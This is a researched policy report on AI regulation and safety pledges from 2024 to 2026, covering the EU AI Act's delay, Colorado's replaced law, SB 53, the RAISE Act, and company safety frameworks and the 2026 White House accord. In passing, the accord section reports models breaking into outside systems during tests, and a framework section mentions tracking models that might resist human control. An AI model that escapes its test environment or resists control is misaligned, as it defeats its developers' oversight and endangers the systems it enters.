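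The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it expected no agreement. That reason is believable, since national governments had made little progress on the directive in more than two years. Some people suspected American pressure because US Vice President JD Vance had criticized European AI rules in Paris the same week. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, objected strongly, but the Commission withdrew it that October.

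The withdrawal did not affect a separate law on defective products, which Parliament and the Council had passed in 2024. That law treats software as a product and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by a hiring system, which the withdrawn directive could have made easier to prove.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

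The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It is formally a "regulation", but Parliament and the Council enacted it, so it is much closer to an American statute than to an agency rule.

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk AI, which includes systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or credit, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Developers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system complies before they sell it.

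The Act describes these duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonized standards. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The first standard came out in October 2026.

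In July 2025 dozens of European chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but on November 19 it proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the high-risk rules (Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*).

Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on a text on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on June 29, and it entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started.

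| Provision | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
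| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains the delay in its opening paragraphs. Standards were late, and national governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Together these problems had made the burden on companies "heavier than expected". Keeping the old start date could have raised costs too much to be justified.

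### What the Omnibus changed besides dates

Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described the deal between the European Parliament and Council as a loosening of industry's duties. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complained that it loosened too little. She thinks the AI Act overregulates high-risk AI, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time.

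Köver's description is more accurate, because some changes will last. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on sale when they start, unless its developer significantly changes the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged, although under the old timetable the tool would have had to comply from its first day. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

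Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines. They narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and legislators reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such learning. Late standards can justify delaying the high-risk rules, but they do not explain this change, which legislators attributed to the burden on smaller companies.

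Parliament and the Council changed the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, with final deadlines in case the standards were late, but legislators chose fixed dates. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring developers to register systems that had a sensitive use but that the developers had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators kept the requirement and shortened the form. The ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

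They also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's chatbot. It can order access to these systems, inspect premises and impose fines, none of which UK AISI can do. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

### The duties on general-purpose models

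This process left the EU's frontier rules almost unchanged. The law firm Steptoe notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties that already applied to general-purpose models.

Since August 2, 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

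For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how it will use this power.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models who sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they would not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty.

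Signing the code is voluntary, but the law still requires Meta to meet the duties behind it and to persuade the AI Office by other means that it has done so. Canada's voluntary code has no such law behind it.

The code still has a weaker status than a standard, because only a standard creates a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding act. Legislators reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" anyway, and that developers can rely on a code the authorities have found adequate.

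### Colorado's act, which never took effect

Colorado passed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to keep high-risk systems from causing "algorithmic discrimination," meaning unlawful unequal treatment in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. Companies would also have needed risk-management programs and impact assessments.

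Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on a revision in 2025, so they delayed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. A task force that Polis had convened then spent six months on a new framework, according to Colorado House Democrats.

On May 1, 2026, senators introduced a bill based on its work. A committee held a hearing on May 5, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Because of the new law, the 2024 act will never take effect, as Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out.

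| Subject | Act of 2024 | Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2026, then June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments and risk programs | Required | Dropped |
| Information from developers to their customers | Required | Required |
| Notice to people affected | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
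| Correction of data and human review | Required, with exceptions | Required on request |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give 60 days to fix a violation |

Colorado's new act mostly gives people rights after software has affected a decision about them, and it removes the requirement that companies look for discrimination beforehand. Australia made a similar change when it dropped its guardrails, though Colorado put the remedies that apply after a decision into a statute.

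xAI had sued to block the 2024 act on April 9, making six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case. Harmeet Dhillon, who runs its civil rights division, said that states could not make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

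Lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and the task force had begun its work months before xAI sued. The federal intervention, which came a week before the new bill, did not start that effort, though it may have made a deal more urgent. The lawsuit could still delay the replacement, which is otherwise due to take effect on January 1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

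### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, which many of them had previously only promised to do.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended in 2026 |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
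| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

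SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Neither state can block a model's release.

Both states had considered stronger laws. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required California developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. Most of the weakening in both states happened before the laws took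 effect, when companies had the best chance of influencing them.

There has been little visible enforcement. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and no public penalty appears to have followed. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, but under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026).

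### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, most state AI laws by passing a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Senators rewrote the ban to pressure states through federal broadband money, then negotiated a shorter version, but that deal collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

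Fewer senators opposed the ban than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he knew the ban would fail. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass the ban, this time through the annual defense bill, but could not get the votes.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws. An order cannot cancel a state statute, so he used lawsuits and federal funding instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. Colorado's act was the only state law he singled out.

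The White House sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg connects to the same campaign. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that officials' July proposal against state AI laws mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had repealed the ban two months earlier.

The Justice Department has so far had less success in court. It supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that "nudify" people in pictures and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of harms favored the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

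Minnesota won on narrow grounds. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on the fact that xAI had waited almost three months to sue, and did not discuss whether the ban violated the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day. In Colorado, the legislature repealed the 2024 act before the court had ruled on it. Neither case therefore shows how judges would treat a law on catastrophic risk such as SB 53.

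Congress is a greater threat to SB 53 than these lawsuits. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In exchange, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Frontier rules could end up stronger or weaker, depending on how the federal duties compare with those in California and New York and what happens after three years. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic risks. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

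### How the laws compare with orders and advisories

| Measure | Time needed to change it | Who had to agree | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's duty to report on frontier models | Less than a day | The president | No duty to report |
| India's permission clause | Two weeks | The ministry | No permission requirement |
| EU high-risk duties | Just over eight months | Parliament and Council | Most duties, 12 to 16 months later |
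| Colorado's 2024 act | Two weeks, after a six-month task force and two years of argument | Both chambers and the governor | Information, explanations and human review |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | No significant change | – | All of them |
| California's SB 53 | No change | – | All of it |

Changing the laws generally took longer, and the arguments happened in public. Europe's data protection authorities published an opinion on the Omnibus in January 2026, five months before the final vote, and legislators explained each main change in the law itself. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's AI order three days before the White House explained why. Colorado is a partial exception, because the public had only four days to read the new bill before its first hearing, although most of the ideas had been circulating for months.

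Legislators postponed these laws too, which weakens the claim that laws proved harder to reverse. Colorado's act never took effect, and the EU's high-risk rules have yet to start. A job applicant whom hiring software unfairly rejects this month gets no more help from either law than from a withdrawn advisory.

That is a fair criticism of laws with distant start dates. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it also lets opponents organize before anyone depends on the law. The chip export rule was vulnerable for the same reason. Duties already in force were more likely to keep their substance, as the EU's existing bans, its rules on general-purpose models and SB 53 all did. The staff-training duty is the only clear exception among these laws. Biden's reporting duty had also been in force for about a year, but a new president still revoked it.

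Postponing rules also left more in place than revoking them did. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems are still law, with fixed dates for taking effect, and another delay would need new majorities in Parliament and the Council. Colorado's legislators replaced their act with another binding one. Trump revoked the duty to report on frontier models and put nothing binding in its place.

The frontier laws may have lasted partly because they require little. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, most large developers already published safety frameworks, and both laws affect only a handful of rich companies. Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk rules would have reached thousands of businesses, many of which objected. California and New York also rejected stronger bills before enacting these. The two laws are good evidence that a statute can protect modest duties to publish and report,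 but no state has yet tested whether a law that could stop a release would last as long.

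## Safety pledges by AI companies to governments, 2023 to 2026

Large developers could accept SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly because they had already promised governments much of what the two laws require. They made three main sets of promises about frontier models: to the White House in July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. No signatory appears to have formally withdrawn from any of them. But many companies never showed that they had kept their promises, and several loosened the policies meant to carry them out.

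### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies agreed to eight commitments with Biden's White House in July 2023, three months before he signed his executive order. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

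1. have employees and outsiders red-team models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
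8. use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

The first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then on the market. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. That was a sensible correction, because under the July wording the promises would not have applied to a company still catching up with GPT-4.

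The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They did not say whose regulations would count or who would decide. A developer could now argue that the EU's rules or SB 53 have replaced some of the commitments, though none appears to have done so publicly.

### What the companies could show

Biden's officials set up no system to check whether companies were keeping their commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator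 described.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The results varied even more from one promise to another:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
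| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on the promises that suited their business. Every developer wants customers to know what its models can do, so the White House pledge probably had little to do with the perfect score for reporting capabilities. The high average for identifying AI-generated content, 92 percent, is also misleading, because Wang and colleagues automatically gave the points to the half of companies that did not make models that produce audio or images.

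The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This matters for frontier safety because a thief who copies the weights can remove a model's safeguards. The paper gives the average score as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only 17 percent is consistent with the individual scores it reports.

The scores measure what companies disclosed and may understate what they did, so a zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reason not to reveal their defenses to thieves. The researchers scored other cases generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

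The study also cannot separate the effect of the pledge from what companies would have done anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent, although both had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing practices. That seems likely, since several September signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly sell software and do not build frontier models.

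OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers found no public evidence that the other 14 companies had shared any. The commitment was most useful where a government office existed to receive the information and had negotiated how companies would share it.

### The promise in Seoul to hold models back

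On May 21, 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains. The signatories included the largest American developers, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

Each company agreed to write a safety framework for severe risks and to follow a sequence of steps:

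1. Assess a model's risks before release and throughout its life.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches one.
5. In the extreme case, do not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

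For example, a developer might consider it intolerable for a model to give an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed the model could do this, the developer would have to add safeguards until it judged the remaining risk acceptable, or stop. Biden's order had required companies only to report such a result.

The weakness is that the company itself sets the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. The signatories agreed to seek input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate". A company that wanted to release a model could raise its threshold without clearly breaking the promise.

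### Who met the Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. This promise was much easier to check than anything in the 2023 commitments, because it required a public document by a set date.

By March 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a safety framework, according to a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the Seoul summit. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those missing from the list. xAI was included for a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but did not finish until August.

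Several companies published their safety frameworks in the weeks around the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline had an effect. The other eight did not publish one, and the governments in Paris took no action in response. Mistral later agreed to write a safety framework when it signed the EU's code of practice.

In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that adopted the best practice from every rival would still have scored only 52 percent. The companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them pause development. Without a clear point for pausing, the promise to hold a model back has little substance. A low score does not in itself mean that a company broke its promise,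 though, because SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety information weeks later. That August, in the most public accusation of a breach, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them. No official body was responsible for deciding whether it was, and the matter went no further.

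### How developers rewrote their frameworks

The Seoul commitments make no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, but the three developers with the oldest frameworks have each since added such an exception to their own policies.

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy allowed for loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote that extended this to ordinary competition. If another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would first have to acknowledge publicly that it was doing so.

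Google DeepMind followed in February 2025. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that society gains little if one company protects a dangerous capability while another gives it away.

OpenAI's version, in its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, attracted the most attention. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could block a release, and said it would handle political manipulation through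 its usage rules.

These conditions are stricter than headlines about the clause suggested. But the third is the hardest to apply, because the added risk from another dangerous model will often look small when one is already available. If every developer reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards without any one of them appearing to add much risk.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind. The third version of its policy separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it thought the whole industry should take. The company would still delay development, mainly if it believed that it was clearly ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models,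 with outside review in some cases, and a public plan for improving its safety work.

The company gave three reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others of the danger. Politics in Washington had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards required for the most capable models would be almost impossible for a company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

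That argument describes the incentives reasonably well. A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and influence, and someone else probably still builds the dangerous capability a few months later. But the same was true in September 2023, when Anthropic first made the promise. The promise was valuable because it would apply when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time seemed to be getting closer. Outsiders may well learn more from the new reports than they did from the old thresholds, but promising to report on a danger is a weaker commitment than promising to stop because of it.

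Anthropic had also made a smaller change that is harder to defend on these grounds. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for the model to no longer require protection against certain insiders who already had access to systems that handled the weights. The company may have been right that no developer could yet meet the wider standard, but a framework has little force if a company adjusts it just before a model has to comply.

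Some revisions expanded a framework rather than weakening it. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks and said more about models that might resist human control. Developers have learned a good deal about risks since 2023, and if they could not change their policies, they would soon be testing for the wrong things. But companies can weaken a policy the same way they correct one, by posting a new version, and this makes revisions difficult for governments to handle. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain such changes but does not require the state's approval.

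### Whether anyone withdrew

Trump revoked Biden's executive order but left the 2023 commitments alone, as Wang and colleagues note. The companies had made those promises, so he could not revoke them, and no company announced that it was withdrawing. For most of 2025, no one in government asked about the commitments.

A pledge can easily disappear from public view. In early March 2025, the Midas Project, a nonprofit with no official role, noticed that Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments to the White House from the part of its website that described its voluntary promises. After journalists asked about the removal, Anthropic said that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The company may have only been tidying its website, as its answer implied. By then, the White House no longer had any interest in the commitments.

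The Seoul commitments faded differently, because governments moved on to other subjects. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused on investment and the benefits of AI. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, developers made new voluntary commitments to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These aims are useful but have little to do with the severe-risk thresholds that companies had accepted in Seoul. No summit host published an assessment of which companies had kept their earlier promises.

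A company therefore gained almost nothing by formally withdrawing. Withdrawal would have produced bad headlines, while a company that stayed on the list and did little faced no consequences, so the list of signatories is a poor guide to whether a pledge is still working. Better evidence is whether anyone in government still asks for results. CAISI and UK AISI still did so for model testing, and continued to examine models after the 2023 and 2024 pledges had dropped out of the news, because their staff needed access to do their jobs.

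### The accord of September 2026

The White House began asking again after a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term. The signatories named by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were:

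- Sundar Pichai for Google;
- Dario Amodei for Anthropic;
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta;
- Greg Brockman for OpenAI;
- Elon Musk for xAI;
- Jensen Huang, then chief executive, for Nvidia.

Microsoft and Amazon, which had made both earlier pledges, were not among them.

The companies agreed to four layers of control for frontier models. First, the developer monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the developer should also make sure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal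 teams and the auditor.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main task | Red-team models and report on them | Set thresholds for severe risk and publish a framework | Monitor models and have others check the monitoring |
| Outside check | External red-teaming | Companies explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Independent auditor or evaluator |
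| Promise to hold a model back | None | Yes, if the risk stays above the company's threshold | None in the four layers |
| Who hears the results | The public, governments and other companies | The public, with more detail for governments | A committee of the company's board |
| First deadline | None | February 2025 | Added in December 2026 |

The clause about hacking fills a gap in Trump's June order on voluntary review, which has no rules for containing models during tests. Mascellino connects the clause to the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. By then, Anthropic's count had risen from three cases to four.

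In other respects, the accord commits the companies to less than they had already promised. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, which included thresholds and a promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous. The four layers cover finding and fixing problems, but do not commit a company to delay a release until it has fixed them. They do add a regular outside check on the company's controls, which neither earlier pledge clearly required. That check may be the most useful part for a company that already tests its models carefully.

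Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord creates no new legal requirements, but its text leaves room for later "laws or regulations". According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures, but committed to them regardless.

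The accord is vaguer about regulation than the companies were in 2023, when they expected it to replace their promises. It describes a law only as something that may make sense one day, and nobody agreed to propose or support one. The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, stressed that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who had argued against the June order, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the work finished.

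Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His criticism applies to all three pledges, but most strongly to this one, because what an audit can find depends on what the auditor may examine. A developer could ask an auditor to confirm that its written procedures exist, or to try to break the controls on an unreleased model, and either might count as an independent assessment.

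### The first deadlines

In 2023, Biden's White House collected signed safety pledges from AI companies but set up nothing to follow up on them. Trump's officials created a body for that purpose, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

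The accord itself had no dates. On December 3 the task force met representatives of the six companies, and they agreed on the first ones. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
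| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House published these commitments in a post on X, and they remain voluntary. The companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The wording on oversight is weaker, since each company only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year.

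Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's report that the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement Semafor still called nonbinding. That description is fair. Most of the Seoul signatories met their own deadline, so some or all of these companies will probably have an auditor by January. Outsiders should be able to tell fairly quickly, provided the companies name the firms they hire.

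The order of the deadlines is odd, however, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to check. Starting early could help if auditors point out gaps while the companies are still writing the standards, though an auditor that helped to write them would later be judging its own advice. Stan also points out that the audits have no completion date. A company that signs a contract on December 31 and gives the auditor little to examine would still meet the hiring deadline.

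## What drove the reversals

In eight of the ten main cases, the government that dropped a measure had also issued or promised it, so elections cannot explain most of the reversals. The table leaves out the EU and Colorado laws, which legislators rewrote publicly, and companies' own pledges.

| Measure | Issued | Undone | Days | Government | Stated reason | Who pressed for the change | What followed | Result |
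|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI bill | June 16, 2022 | January 6, 2025 | 935 | Same | None related to AI | No one; a party crisis ended the session | The 2023 voluntary code stayed | Looser |
| US Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 448 | New | Burden on innovation | Trump's campaign, some technology companies | Order 14179 | Looser |
| India's permission clause | March 1, 2024 | March 15, 2024 | 14 | Same | None in the new advisory | Start-ups, foreign companies | A second advisory | Looser on permission, tighter on tracing edits |
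| UK frontier AI bill | Promised July 17, 2024 | Left out of the program of May 13, 2026 | 665 | Same | None | No one openly | Voluntary testing continued | Looser |
| Australia's guardrails | September 5, 2024 | December 2, 2025 | 453 | Same | Existing law is strong enough | Productivity Commission | Six voluntary practices | Looser |
| UK copyright exception | December 2024 | March 2026 | About 450 | Same | Ministers no longer had a preferred option | Musicians, writers, peers | Existing law stayed | Tighter |
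| US chip export rule | January 15, 2025 | May 13, 2025 | 118 | New | Burden, harm to relations with other countries | Chip and cloud companies, allies | Guidance, then a narrower rule | Looser |
| South Africa's draft policy | April 10, 2026 | April 26, 2026 | 16 | Same | Invented sources | Journalists, Article One | A new draft, due in 2027 | Not yet known |
| US review order | Signing set for May 21, 2026 | May 21, 2026 | 0 | Same | Risk to the lead over China | Sacks and some executives | A nearly identical order on June 2 | Looser than the draft, tighter than before it |
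| US ban on foreign users of two Anthropic models | June 12, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 18 | Same | Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic, security researchers | Those commitments | Looser than the ban, tighter than before it |

BIS released the chip rule two days before it was published in the Federal Register. The promise not to enforce it came 118 days after publication. Formal repeal took 673 days.

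How long a policy lasted is a poor guide to how unpopular it was. Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days mainly because Trump could not cancel it until he took office.

### Change of government

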